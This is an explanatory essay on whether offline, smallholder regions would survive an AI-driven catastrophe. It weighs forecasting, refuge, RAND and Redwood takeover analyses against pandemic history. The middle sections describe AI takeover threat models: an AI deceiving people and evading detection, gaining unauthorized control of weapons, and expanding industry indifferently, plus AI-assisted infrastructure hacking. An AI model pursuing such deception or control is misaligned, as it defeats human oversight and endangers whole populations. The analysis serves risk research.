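# Are weakly digitized regions insulated from an AI-driven global catastrophe?

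## Why do people expect low-technology regions to be a refuge?

In research on global catastrophes, a refuge is a place or population that is likely to survive the disaster and able to carry on or rebuild afterwards. Some forecasters and researchers expect regions with little digital technology to serve as refuges in an AI-driven global catastrophe. Such an event would kill or impoverish a large part of humanity worldwide, with AI as its main cause or main tool. Nobody can test that expectation in advance, but researchers can measure what these regions buy, what they grow and how they connect to everywhere else.

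A weakly digitized region is an area where most people are offline or use only basic phones, and where farming, trade and public services run mostly without computers on site. No agency publishes a count of the people living in such regions. The closest substitute is the number of people offline, which the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecoms agency, estimated at about 2.2 billion in 2025. That figure excludes basic-phone users in weakly digitized regions and includes offline people in well-connected cities.

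Many people in these regions are smallholders, who farm small plots, often under two hectares, mainly with family labour. The agricultural economist Sarah Lowder and colleagues estimated in 2021 that the world has about 608 million farms and that 84 percent of them are smaller than two hectares. That is about 510 million small farms, which support two billion people or more at four or five people per household. About a third of the world's farms are in China, where most rural people are online, so the smallholder and offline populations are not the same.

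Subsistence farmers grow food mainly for their own households. They are harder to count than smallholders because most farming households sell something and buy something, and deciding what counts as "mainly" takes judgment. The smallholder figure is best read as a rough upper limit on the number of subsistence farmers.

### The case for escape

The strongest form of the intuition is that an AI is software in a data centre and acts on the world through whatever connects to it, such as power grids, payment systems, factories, phones and computerized weapons. A village with hoes, a well and a seed store has nothing it could control. On this view, the villagers would lose nothing if the grid failed, since they never had it. They already grow food and fetch water without machines, which city dwellers would have to learn while hungry. They also threaten nobody, so even a hostile AI would have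 little reason to spend resources on reaching them.

The best-known version of this reasoning comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. It brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. Each team of participants wrote up its members' arguments. Among other things, participants estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction, or to cut the population below 5,000, by 2030, 2050 and 2100.

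With eight billion people alive, getting below the 5,000 threshold means killing all but about one person in 1.6 million. Several teams had little trouble identifying 5,000 people who might survive. One pointed to the two million or so inhabitants of the Sahara and to perhaps ten thousand people in uncontacted tribes. Another doubted that even a "paperclip maximizer", a thought-experiment AI that pursues some trivial goal with no regard for anything else, would search every small island and jungle village for raw material. A third team compared remote villagers to raccoons, which humans have never set out to exterminate because raccoons are no threat to them.

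The forecasts fit the argument. The superforecasters' median probability of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2.13 percent, and their median for AI causing human extinction was 0.38 percent. The ratio of the two medians is a crude measure, but it suggests they thought fewer than one in five such catastrophes would cause extinction. The AI experts gave extinction a much higher probability, 3 percent.

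It is unclear how much to trust any of this. In *Assessing near-term accuracy in the existential risk persuasion tournament*, the Forecasting Research Institute's staff scored 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. That bears on the remote-villager argument, which depends on scattered people being hard to reach, because more capable AI could reach them more easily. But the institute's review, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk, so the track record doesn't show who was right about the Sahara. Some participants were also more certain than the evidence justifies. Grilo (2024), in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, counted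 7 of 163 forecasters who put the risk of AI extinction at exactly zero.

The AISafety.info explainer *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* grants that an AI might never target remote populations, but argues that this would not save them. A superintelligence in uncontested control of the world could keep doubling its industrial base. It might cover the land with power plants and data centres, scorch the surface with waste heat, or take the planet apart for materials. Remote populations would die as a side effect, much as animals do when people build a dam.

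This is a good reply to the raccoon comparison, since humans have wiped out plenty of species they had nothing against. But it depends on the AI winning completely and caring about something quite alien to human life. The same writers allow that it might care a little about people, or keep some alive as part of a deal. The reply also does not apply where AI is only a tool, as when it helps people start a nuclear war or build a pathogen, two routes to extinction that RAND researchers examined in a 2025 study. In those cases, the forecasters' point about wide dispersal still mostly holds.

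### Refuges that already exist

Remote peoples also came up in a separate literature on bunkers. Several authors had proposed permanently staffed, well-stocked shelters from which a small group could restart civilization. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, examined what such shelters would add to the refuges that already exist by accident. These include some 300,000 communal bunkers in Switzerland, stocked with four and a half months of food, and US nuclear submarines, which carry crews of over a hundred and can stay under for more than 90 days. They also include over 100 "largely uncontacted" peoples, who know how to survive without modern infrastructure and would be very hard to kill all at once.

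The count of uncontacted peoples has since risen, probably because outsiders now document them better. Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) lists at least 196 groups in 10 countries, 95 percent of them in the Amazon.

Beckstead argues that a refuge is useful only if a catastrophe happens, the people inside survive it, and they can then help civilization recover when others could not. Most scenarios fail at least one of these conditions. Earthquakes and hurricanes do too little damage for a refuge to matter, and long-term environmental damage would outlast any shelter. Only an engineered pandemic or a cobalt bomb (a nuclear weapon built to spread long-lived radiation) might conceivably leave a refuge's occupants as the sole survivors, and Beckstead doubts both. After a food crisis or a social collapse, so many farmers, hunters and isolated groups would still be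 alive that a bunker would add very little to the world's stock of people, food or skills. It might add isolation, and a group that can coordinate because its members and supplies are in one place.

The economist Robin Hanson suggested stocking refuges with real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, because a tiny surviving population could not run an industrial society and would have to start again from foraging and simple farming. Beckstead answers that many such people would probably survive without being placed in refuges. If so, their communities already serve as a refuge that nobody has to build.

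But Beckstead makes an exception for runaway AI, classing it with alien invasion as "overkill" because such a powerful hostile force would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors. The tournament teams disagree with Beckstead about the same villagers because they consider what the AI would bother to do, rather than what it could do. Beckstead also warns that hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers without large food reserves might not survive a global food crisis, and that societies without advanced technology may be less likely to rebuild it.

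The policy could also lapse. According to Survival International, loggers, miners, ranchers and others threaten almost half of the uncontacted groups so severely that those groups could disappear within ten years. In the Brazilian Amazon, disease typically kills more than 80 percent of a newly contacted people, because isolation has left them without immunity. Humanity could lose much of this reserve by the mid-2030s even without an AI catastrophe.

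### What "insulated" could mean

People who say that remote regions are insulated may be making any of three claims, and the gaps between them are enormous.

- **The species sense.** Enough people live on to continue the species. The bar is very low. The tournament set it at 5,000, and one advocate of refuges whom Beckstead quotes thought that 100 people might do, since fewer than 100 founders first populated the Americas and Polynesia.
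- **The residents sense.** Most of the people who live in the region survive.
- **The ordinary-life sense.** Life there goes on much as before: people plant, trade, send children to school and see a nurse when they are ill.

If a region of ten million people lost nine million to hunger, it would still be insulated in the sense that the species survived there. Its one million survivors would be 200 times the tournament's threshold for extinction. For the people who lived there, it would be one of the worst disasters in history. The arguments about the Sahara, the raccoons and the uncontacted tribes all concern the survival of the species. They give no reason to think that most residents would survive, but the two claims are easy to confuse.

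The forecasters themselves distinguished extinction from other harm. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a follow-up study by the Forecasting Research Institute, brought together people worried about AI and people sceptical of the danger. The two groups stayed about 20 percentage points apart on the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100, but their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a median of 30 percent, and the worried group 40 percent, to AI causing extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being. These forecasts cover humanity as a whole, so they don't show who would suffer most, but they do show that people who doubt AI will cause extinction can still expect it to cause a good deal of misery.

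People with this intuition also conflate four properties of a place that often occur together: having few computers, being poor, being remote, and being self-sufficient. The uncontacted peoples of the Amazon are remote, offline and self-sufficient, which makes them a persuasive example. But a polar research station is remote, rich and full of computers, and its staff eat imported food. A family in an urban slum may be poor and offline but live ten minutes from a bank's head office and buy every meal.

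Having few computers protects a region against cyberattacks, distance slows the spread of disease, and self-sufficiency helps when trade stops. Poverty makes nearly everything worse, because a poor household has less to sell or fall back on when prices rise. Knowing that a region is offline helps a planner assess its risk from cyberattacks, but helps very little with the other dangers.

### One village

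Miller Hill is a farming community in Careysburg District, Liberia, in the same county as the capital, Monrovia. Harmon (2026), in *Iran War Prices Liberia’s Small Farmers Out of Fertilizer, Threatening Harvests*, describes Aaron Moore, a 49-year-old farmer who has grown peppers and cucumbers there for more than four years. The harvest helps feed his six children and pay their school fees. In November 2026 the leaves of his pepper plants were turning yellow because he could no longer afford fertilizer.

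We can assume, in the intuition's favour, that Miller Hill has no computer, smartphone or power line. It then has no direct exposure, which is the harm that can arrive through an area's own computers, networks and machines. An AI could wreck every networked device on Earth without damaging anything on Moore's plot.

Moore was affected differently. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and Iran largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which nearly a third of the world's traded fertilizer had passed. Supplies shrank and prices rose, in Liberia as elsewhere, and Moore stopped buying fertilizer, though he lived thousands of kilometres from the fighting. This is indirect exposure, which means harm that occurs because something brought in from elsewhere, such as fertilizer, fuel, food or money, stops coming, or because a disease or a changed climate spreads to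 the area. None of this depends on a computer in Miller Hill. The traders who buy vegetables there could bring in a pathogen, and if a nuclear war filled the upper atmosphere with smoke, the sky would darken over Moore's peppers too.

This was a mild catastrophe. A single strait closed while the rest of the world economy kept running, and Moore is still farming. Liberia could also look abroad for help. The African Development Bank had paid for fertilizer for the country's rice farmers under an emergency programme that ended in 2024, and the government was discussing cheaper supplies with OCP Africa, a fertilizer company based in Morocco, though they had not signed a deal. In a worldwide disaster, the bank and the company would be in trouble too.

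Some smallholders depend less on the outside world than others. *Farming into drought* (Nyasulu, 2026) describes Masozi Takondwa Moyo, a mother of five in Fuzani Nyangulu, a village in northern Malawi. Drought cut the maize harvest from her half-acre to five bags in 2024. She began using manure and box ridges, low earth walls that hold rainwater around the plants, and later harvested 20 bags, plus some beans and soya. Better rain may explain part of the increase. Still, the crop helped to meet her family's food needs, and manure does not have to be shipped through the Strait of Hormuz, as some imported fertilizer does.

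Moyo is much closer than Moore to the self-reliant farmer people imagine, but she is vulnerable to the weather. Forecasters expected a strong El Niño, a warming of the Pacific that shifts rainfall across much of the world, for her next season. *El Niño and rising fertilizer costs* (International Food Policy Research Institute, 2026) models what El Niño and the war's effect on fuel and fertilizer prices could together do to Malawi. In its average scenario, about 4.6 million more Malawians become undernourished in 2027, and nearly 500,000 more fall into poverty.

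## Which AI catastrophes would reach a place with few computers?

Researchers usually sort AI catastrophes by who causes them. Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether anyone meant to kill and, if so, whether it was a state, an institution, a few individuals or the AI itself. For a village without computers, how the harm travels matters more. An engineered disease is just as deadly whether a terrorist or a rogue AI released it, and in either case it has to reach the village.

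Most scenarios in the literature are versions of six: an attack on power grids and industry, an engineered pandemic, nuclear war, deliberate heating of the climate, slow economic displacement, and a takeover by a misaligned AI (one whose goals differ from what its developers intended) that then expands its own industry. Several of these are older dangers that AI might make worse. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of the academic literature, lists nuclear weapons, engineered biology, climate change and AI among human-made threats.

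### Attacks on power grids and industry

Having few computers should help most against cyberattacks on infrastructure, because the attacker has to break into the systems that run power stations, refineries, ports and factories. Hackers already use AI for this. Between December 2025 and February 2026, some used commercial AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, against the water and drainage utility of Monterrey, Mexico, according to OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026). They got into the utility's office network and then tried to reach the computers that control its pumps and valves. The security firm Dragos, in *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications*, describes this as the first documented AI-assisted attack on such systems. The attackers built and refined their tools almost in real time, including one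 17,000 lines long, but Dragos found no evidence that they got into the control computers, according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*.

Later attacks did a little more damage. Axios' *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) describes a wave of intrusions into American water systems that changed the water pressure in some towns and led officials to advise boiling water as a precaution. Around the same time, Iranian-backed hackers reportedly forced a British power plant to shut down for four days, without affecting the national supply. US officials warned in August that attackers were using an AI-generated script against a common type of industrial controller. George Mason University's Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI describes this activity as mostly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destruction.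 The sectors most affected included energy, chemicals, and food and agriculture.

Security specialists told Axios that AI had cut the time, money and expertise hackers need more than it had changed how they break in. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported new research in October showing that attackers are still improving. Defenders have the same tools. US Energy Department officials say AI is helping them find weak points in the grid and model how critical systems depend on one another (Federal News Network, *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations*, 2026).

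A four-day shutdown at one plant is far smaller than a loss of industry, which means a worldwide, lasting failure of electricity and of the factories and transport that depend on it. To cause one, an attacker would have to hit many differently built grids at about the same time and keep hitting them while engineers made repairs. So far, one obstacle has probably been a shortage of people who understand the equipment, and AI eases that shortage. AI does much less to stop engineers from replacing parts and running some machinery by hand.

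If an attack did succeed on that scale, an offline village would be affected indirectly. Trucks would stop bringing fertilizer, fuel and medicine, and relatives in town would stop sending money. Harvests would fall, especially where farming relied heavily on those goods. Any nearby phone network would also have its own weaknesses.

### Pandemic, nuclear war and a heated climate

The most detailed work on these three dangers is *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025 by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of RAND, an American research organization. According to Vermeer's account in Scientific American, *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, the team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed. They then tried to disprove it. They asked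 only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try, and they did not count a global catastrophe or societal collapse that fell short of extinction.

That is the species sense of "insulated" in its purest form. A scenario that killed seven billion people would have left the hypothesis standing.

**Nuclear war.** Nobody would target Miller Hill, Aaron Moore's village in Liberia, but a nuclear war would still affect it by darkening the sky with smoke and ending trade. Vermeer's team considered an AI that could launch all the warheads in nine countries' stockpiles, more than 12,000 in total. They concluded that blast, fallout and nuclear winter would most likely still leave survivors. Even if the AI targeted the places with the most to burn, the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's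 usable farmland. But humanity could survive even if farmers in Miller Hill had too little sun to ripen their maize.

The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the RAND report at length, lists three ways AI could help to start such a war. A government might put AI into its chain of nuclear decisions, an AI might deceive the people in that chain with propaganda or false technical data, or an AI might gain control without authorization.

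Critch and Tsimerman imagine a different war, in which automation makes countries more self-sufficient, so trade restrains them less. Their armies program "red lines" into fleets of drones, and one violation triggers the next until the fighting kills almost all humans. They don't explain why fleets fighting each other would also kill people in places no army cares about, so their scenario accounts for the end of states but not of remote villages.

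**Engineered pandemic.** Traders, returning relatives, soldiers or refugees would carry the disease to a village. How long isolation can delay it is a separate question. In another of Critch and Tsimerman's scenarios, a robotics company at war with governments releases lethal pathogens and offers its private vaccine in negotiations. The negotiations fail, and most people die within months.

RAND's team judged a pandemic a plausible extinction threat. Vermeer notes that a pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But if such a disease infected everyone in a village of 500, the expected number of survivors would be 0.05, so about 19 in 20 such villages would have none.

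The researchers thought a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100 percent lethality. But they expected some communities to isolate themselves once they understood the danger, so the AI would have to find and kill those people by other means. The researchers could not say whether this was a likely route to extinction, but they would not rule it out.

**Deliberate heating.** Distance would not protect a region from this, because the gases that cause it spread through the whole atmosphere. RAND's team concluded that ordinary climate change would not cause human extinction even if an AI accelerated it, because people would move, to the poles if necessary. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the weight of plastic the world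 makes each year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable for humans.

The report concedes that this is a true extinction threat and might falsify the hypothesis, but says it is unclear what AI would contribute. Somebody would have to make these gases on an enormous scale and hide the production from international monitoring, which is hard with or without AI. In this scenario, the two million people of the Sahara, whom one team of forecasters picked as likely survivors, would be among the first whose home became too hot to live in.

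### Slow economic displacement

In Critch and Tsimerman's slowest scenario, no one intends the catastrophe. Language models take over business correspondence, humanoid robots become common from 2027, and some countries grant robots legal rights. AI advisers, and later AI politicians, take over much of government. In 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons and soon produce and consume most of what the world makes. In one region after another, solar panels and other infrastructure for machines become more profitable than crops. Food supplies shrink, and most of the people who remain die of starvation or pollution within a few years. Kulveit and colleagues describe a more general version, which they call "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose control of the economy, politics and culture they depend on.

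The timetable looks very fast, and the scenario depends on governments almost everywhere standing by while their voters starve. It is more useful as a guide to the direction of harm. People who eat what they grow are not competing for wages, so the collapse of the labour market would hit them later than office workers. But they are vulnerable to losing their land. Solar developers look for cheap, sunny land, which many weakly digitized regions have, and a family that holds its field by custom rather than by registered title would find it hard to refuse a government-backed company.

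Smaller losses would come well before that. Moore sells his peppers partly to pay for school, and he would lose that money if his customers lost their jobs. But automation might make fertilizer and tools cheaper, so a farmer with some cash could benefit in the early years.

### Takeover and the side effects of AI industry

The AISafety.info article *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* predicts that an AI's industrial growth would kill remote people as a side effect. It contrasts this growth with a nuclear explosion, which has a limited blast radius, and a pandemic, which eventually runs into people with antibodies. An AI's industry would keep growing until it ran short of matter and energy, which would happen only at the scale of the solar system. This growth would reach a village through the village's land, water and air.

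One objection is that the solar system is big enough for an AI to mine asteroids and leave Earth alone. *But why would the AI kill us?* replies that living things are fuel, and that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times the energy that a square metre of sunlight delivers in a day. That figure is quoted from memory, and even if it is right, the AI would gain only about ten days of sunlight. The reply therefore works only for an AI that cares a great deal about small delays. The same source explains that an AI might care because a faster start would let it get to more galaxies before the expansion of the universe puts them out of reach.

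The argument also depends on the takeover succeeding. The possibility that an AI is stopped partway deserves more attention than it gets, because many people would still be alive after the AI had wrecked the grid or started an epidemic. A village would then face one of the other scenarios.

The table compares the six. The answers about residents are the least certain, because most depend on how much a household buys and how quickly it could manage without those purchases.

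| Scenario | Route to an offline village | Does the species survive? | Do most residents survive? | Does ordinary life survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on grids and industry | Fertilizer, fuel, medicine and money stop arriving | Yes | Depends on how much they buy | No, if the failure lasts |
| Engineered pandemic | Visitors and returning residents bring the infection | Probably, if some groups stay isolated | Only if the disease never arrives or turns out mild | No |
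| Nuclear war | Smoke dims and cools the sky; trade stops | Very probably, on RAND's analysis | Depends on food reserves and local cooling | No |
| Deliberate heating | The air itself | Not in RAND's extreme case | No, in the extreme case | No |
| Slow displacement | Lost customers and wages, then lost land | Probably, though not in Critch and Tsimerman's story | Depends on whether they keep their land | It wears away over years |
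| Takeover, then industrial expansion | Land, water and air | Only if the AI spares people or someone stops it | Same condition | Very unlikely |

### Could an AI reach everyone?

RAND's team concluded that an AI could not wipe out humanity unless it had four things:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants
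- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it, and to avoid detection for long enough
- the ability to keep operating with no humans to maintain it.

The last requirement protects remote communities the most. They would be the hardest people to reach, so an AI would still be trying to reach them after most engineers and power-station workers had died. According to the report, the infrastructure AI currently relies on would "almost certainly shut down" before then. As long as that is true, an AI that killed most of humanity would probably destroy itself too.

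The timing of the four capabilities is harder to estimate. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that existing systems could not cause a loss of control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), which also notes recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to.

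The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on extinction risk, responded with *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). Its main objection is that an AI might first take control while killing few people, and could then cause extinction, if that were its goal, by any means and over any length of time. Conquerors seldom start by killing everybody. The Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered after the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed 1,150 people, about one in every 8,000 inhabitants of the country. In the discussion below the post, a defender of this view adds that there would be "no hurry", because an AI in lasting control could have billions of years.

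The post also objects that RAND had no good reason to assume a superintelligence would restrict itself to three methods. One reader thought this was unfair because RAND had deliberately considered only methods that could cause extinction, and said critics should name one it had missed.

The point about time seriously weakens RAND's case. Lasting control would largely give an AI three of the four capabilities. It would already control the physical systems, it would have little need for secrecy, and it could spend decades having people build the robots that would later replace them. Distance delays an attacker, which helps if the attacker is about to lose its power supply but does little if it can come back in fifty years.

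The Rotterdam comparison is weaker than it looks, though. Germany lost the Netherlands within five years, so the occupation is a poor example of permanent control, and most of the Dutch survived it. The occupiers did murder about three quarters of the country's Jews, which supports the claim that control makes killing easier, but they did so deliberately. The Observatory's argument, like RAND's list, still depends on an AI that aims to kill people.

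The side-effects argument doesn't require an AI that seeks extinction, only one that is powerful and indifferent. It therefore conflicts with RAND's conclusion that extinction is implausible unless someone is seeking it. But RAND drew that conclusion about nuclear weapons, pathogens and geoengineering, and did not consider an AI economy spreading over the planet, so its report doesn't rebut the argument. AISafety.info, in turn, assumes what RAND found so difficult, which is an AI that has already won and can run everything without humans.

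Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates how much an otherwise indifferent AI would have to care about people to spare them, though the author calls the numbers low-effort and very speculative. Keeping humans alive would probably delay an AI's industrial growth by less than a month and take perhaps less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually use, so a very slight preference for human survival might be enough. The author thinks such a preference is about 85 percent likely, whether it comes from training or from deals with other beings who care about us. The estimate also allows for AIs that are impatient, racing one another to industrialize, or careless about small priorities.

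The resulting estimate is that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of the people then alive would die, and the probability of extinction is about 25 percent. Extinction here means that everyone is dead within 300 years because of the takeover, so the 25 percent includes some futures in which today's villagers die of old age.

One commenter agreed with the structure of the argument but put the chance that an AI would care even "a little bit" no higher than 10 to 15 percent. That estimate removes most of the argument's optimism. Nobody has good evidence about what a superintelligence would care about, so the disagreement will be hard to settle.

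In Redwood's breakdown, industrial expansion accounts for about 30 of the 50 percentage points of expected deaths. Most of the rest come from the takeover itself, when an AI might kill people who could resist it, or when failed attempts might cause pandemics. Remote farmers would probably do better than average during the fighting because they pose no threat, but they would lose that advantage once industrial expansion began. Even an AI that spared people might not leave them in place. The author notes that an AI with a slight preference for human survival could boil the oceans and keep some humans in a shelter, which would count as insulation only in the sense that the species survived.

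### Harms short of extinction

Most of the argument so far has been about whether anyone would survive. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI, examines what would happen to poorer countries if AI became as good as people at most economically valuable work. It covers more than 130 countries, excluding China and Singapore, and describes six kinds of harm. The researchers expect the damage in these countries to be disproportionately large because of their existing weaknesses.

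Economic loss comes first. Many poorer countries depend on cheap labour and natural resources for income. If software can do the work of a call centre, companies in rich countries have less reason to pay for one abroad, and the same will be true of factories if robots become cheap enough. The countries that own the AI would collect most of the gains. An offline village would face a milder form of the slow-displacement scenario, with fewer jobs in town, less money sent home, and a government with less to spend on clinics and roads.

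AI could make war more common and more destructive. Africa had about 31 conflicts involving states in 2020, and over 50 between non-state groups in 2017. Autonomous weapons make fighting easier because the side that uses them risks fewer of its own soldiers, and they give untrained fighters skills they lack. Abungu and colleagues argue that armed groups in poor countries could obtain such weapons, though some scholars expect these groups to lack the necessary expertise and computing power. They say that foreign backers already supply drones to the factions in Sudan, that smugglers and commercial sellers offer other routes, and that prices will fall. This seems the most serious of the six for remote places, because fighting often happens there and drones can attack people who have no phones.

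The paper's third concern is authoritarian government. AI makes surveillance and censorship cheap, and an automated force is less likely than soldiers to refuse an order on grounds of conscience. Many of these countries have recent experience of dictatorship, and their courts, data-protection laws and civil society are often too weak to prevent this. Cameras and phone monitoring would reach townspeople first. An offline farmer might escape the monitoring but would still live under the government it kept in power.

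Manipulation and cultural domination by AI mostly reach people through screens, so a lack of devices gives some protection. But Abungu and colleagues worry that people in developing countries trust AI more than people in rich ones do, and that less education makes false claims harder to spot. Adult literacy in sub-Saharan Africa was 66 percent in 2020, against 89 percent worldwide. Abungu and colleagues also expect AI trained mostly on Western text to displace other cultures.

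The last of the six is mass death from misaligned AI, which they consider especially unjust when the victims did little to build the technology and benefited little from it.

The paper does not estimate how large any of these harms would be, and it mostly leaves out how cheap medical or farming advice might help the same people. Its argument relies on well-documented existing weaknesses and on AI forecasts that were uncertain when it was published. But it shows that a region with few computers can suffer badly from AI even without a global catastrophe.

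Being offline can also be temporary. Less than one percent of people in Myanmar had internet access in 2011, when the country was emerging from decades of isolation under military rule, but about 44 percent had it by 2020. Internet access brought information and new ways to earn money, but also hate speech and disinformation that worsened ethnic violence. A mob that organizes online can attack people who have never been online.

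## Does remoteness protect people from a pandemic?

Isolation should help more in a pandemic than in other catastrophes. Smoke and industrial gases drift everywhere, but a human disease mostly travels with people, so a place that nobody enters should stay free of it. Many weakly digitized regions are far from any city, and the 1918 influenza and COVID-19 pandemics can help show whether that distance keeps visitors out.

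### The two Samoas

In 1918 the Samoan islands formed two territories less than 100 kilometres apart, one under New Zealand and the other under the United States. On 7 November the steamer *Talune* reached Western Samoa from Auckland, and officials let the passengers land although some were ill. Influenza then killed 19 to 22 percent of Western Samoa's population, the worst death rate recorded anywhere in that pandemic. From 23 November American Samoa held all arrivals for five days before letting them ashore. The disease did not arrive there until 1920, and the territory, which had about 8,000 people, recorded no deaths from it.

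*Protective Effect of Maritime Quarantine in South Pacific Jurisdictions, 1918–19 Influenza Pandemic* (McLeod, Baker and colleagues, 2008) compiles the surviving records for 11 places in the region, eight of which are in the table. The range for Tahiti includes a lower estimate from *Modeling the Impact of Pandemic Influenza on Pacific Islands* (Wilson, Mansoor and colleagues, 2005).

| Place | Treatment of arriving ships | Influenza arrived | Deaths per 1,000 people |
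|---|---|---|---|
| American Samoa | Held everyone for 5 days | 1920 | None recorded |
| Tasmania | Held everyone for 7 days | August 1919 | 0.8 |
| Mainland Australia | Held everyone for 7 days | January 1919 | 2.4 |
| New Caledonia | Australia held outbound ships for 7 days | July 1921 | Under 10 |
| New Zealand | No systematic control | October 1918 | 7.4 |
| Fiji | Released passengers without symptoms | 1918 | 52 |
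| Tahiti | Released passengers without symptoms | 1918 | 100 to 190 |
| Western Samoa | Let passengers land | November 1918 | 190 to 220 |

Distance alone did very little to protect the South Pacific islands from influenza. Ships carried it to nearly all of them, and the remote Lau and Yasawa groups in Fiji were the only part of the region with no reported outbreak between 1918 and 1922. Strict quarantine worked much better, but it had to include people who looked well. Fiji and Tahiti let such people through, and their quarantines failed as a result.

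Quarantine doesn't fully explain the differences in death rates. New Zealand had no systematic border control, yet its death rate was less than a twentieth of Western Samoa's. Poverty, crowding and earlier exposure to influenza may account for much of that gap, but McLeod and colleagues lacked the records to separate their effects. They report that food shortages and a lack of medical help made the epidemic worse in Western Samoa.

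### COVID-19 in villages without roads

The Peruvian Amazon is close to a natural test of whether remoteness protects people. Many of its villages have no road, so people and goods arrive by river. Takasaki, Abizaid and Coomes (2022), in *COVID-19 contagion across remote communities in tropical forests*, surveyed the leaders of 435 such communities by telephone. The communities were on average 261 kilometres by river from the nearest city, and the farthest was almost 900 kilometres away.

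Peru reported the region's first case on 16 March 2020 and declared a national lockdown the same day. By the end of June, 91 percent of the communities had at least one case, counting suspected ones. Distance delayed the virus. Doubling a community's distance from a city cut its chance of having a case by the end of April by about 16 percentage points. Stopping the public boats delayed the virus about as much as an extra 170 kilometres of river would have. By July the more remote Indigenous communities had caught up with the others.

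Government aid was part of the reason. To collect cash support, people had to go to a bank in a city or district capital, and in 82 percent of communities someone had made that trip before the July survey. The same thing seems to have happened elsewhere in the Peruvian Amazon. Condorcanqui, a mostly Indigenous province in one of the last Peruvian regions to report a case, had 64 recorded cases per 1,000 people by late July, against 12 nationally, according to *Epidemiological Analysis of COVID-19 Cases in Native Amazonian Communities from Peru*. Crowding in towns to collect aid was one of the causes.

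Remoteness did not protect Bolivia's Tsimane, about 17,000 people who farm, fish and hunt along Amazonian rivers, from COVID-19. Antibody tests on 612 of them after the first wave suggested that 81 percent had caught the virus. Kraft, Seabright and colleagues (2023), in *Metapopulation dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 transmission in a small-scale Amazonian society*, had built a computer model from two decades of records on who meets whom, and it gave almost the same figure. Villages 70 kilometres from a market town had infection rates similar to those of villages 10 kilometres away, and the smallest communities had the worst outbreaks. The Tsimane share meals and houses, and they visit other villages on about 9 percent of days, so one infected traveller was enough to start an outbreak that spread from village to village.

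Deaths are much harder to pin down:

- In the Peruvian river communities, leaders' reports put COVID-19 deaths between mid-March and July 2020 at no more than 69 per 100,000 people, according to *COVID-19 and protection measures adopted in rural amazon communities*.
- Brazil's health ministry counted 839 deaths among 55,821 confirmed Indigenous cases by February 2023, figures that appear in *Genomic characterization of SARS-CoV-2 from an indigenous reserve*. That is 1.5 percent, against 2.8 percent for all Brazilians over a shorter period.
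- Community studies across Latin America found that anywhere from none to 49 percent of Indigenous patients died, according to the review *Seroprevalence and lethality by SARS-CoV-2 in indigenous populations*. Most of the studies were small and unrepresentative.

The first two figures are less reassuring than they look because they count only deaths that somebody noticed and reported. They are probably also low because these populations are young and COVID-19 mostly killed old people. A disease that killed people of all ages would remove that advantage. If it killed 30 percent of those who caught it and spread as widely as COVID-19 did among the Tsimane, about one villager in four would die, a slightly higher share than in Western Samoa in 1918.

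### What a closed border needs

The places that kept a pandemic out had few points of entry and somebody with the power to close them. They heard about the disease before it arrived. They could also live for a long time on what they had, or receive cargo without letting the crew mix with residents.

In 1918, the sea gave islands some protection from the pandemic because many voyages were long enough for an infection to run its course on board, and port officials could make ships anchor offshore. Air travel removed that advantage. By 2009, airlines served every Pacific island country and territory except Tokelau and Pitcairn, and *Influenza surveillance in the Pacific Island countries and territories* concluded that timely quarantine was unrealistic for most of them.

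In 2020 many Pacific governments stopped flights to keep COVID-19 out. At the start of November, 11 countries had still reported no cases, according to Kelman (2022), in *Pandemic and postpandemic islandness*. Nine were Pacific island states, and the other two, North Korea and Turkmenistan, had dubious statistics. Some of the nine are poor and weakly digitized, so poverty does not rule out this kind of protection.

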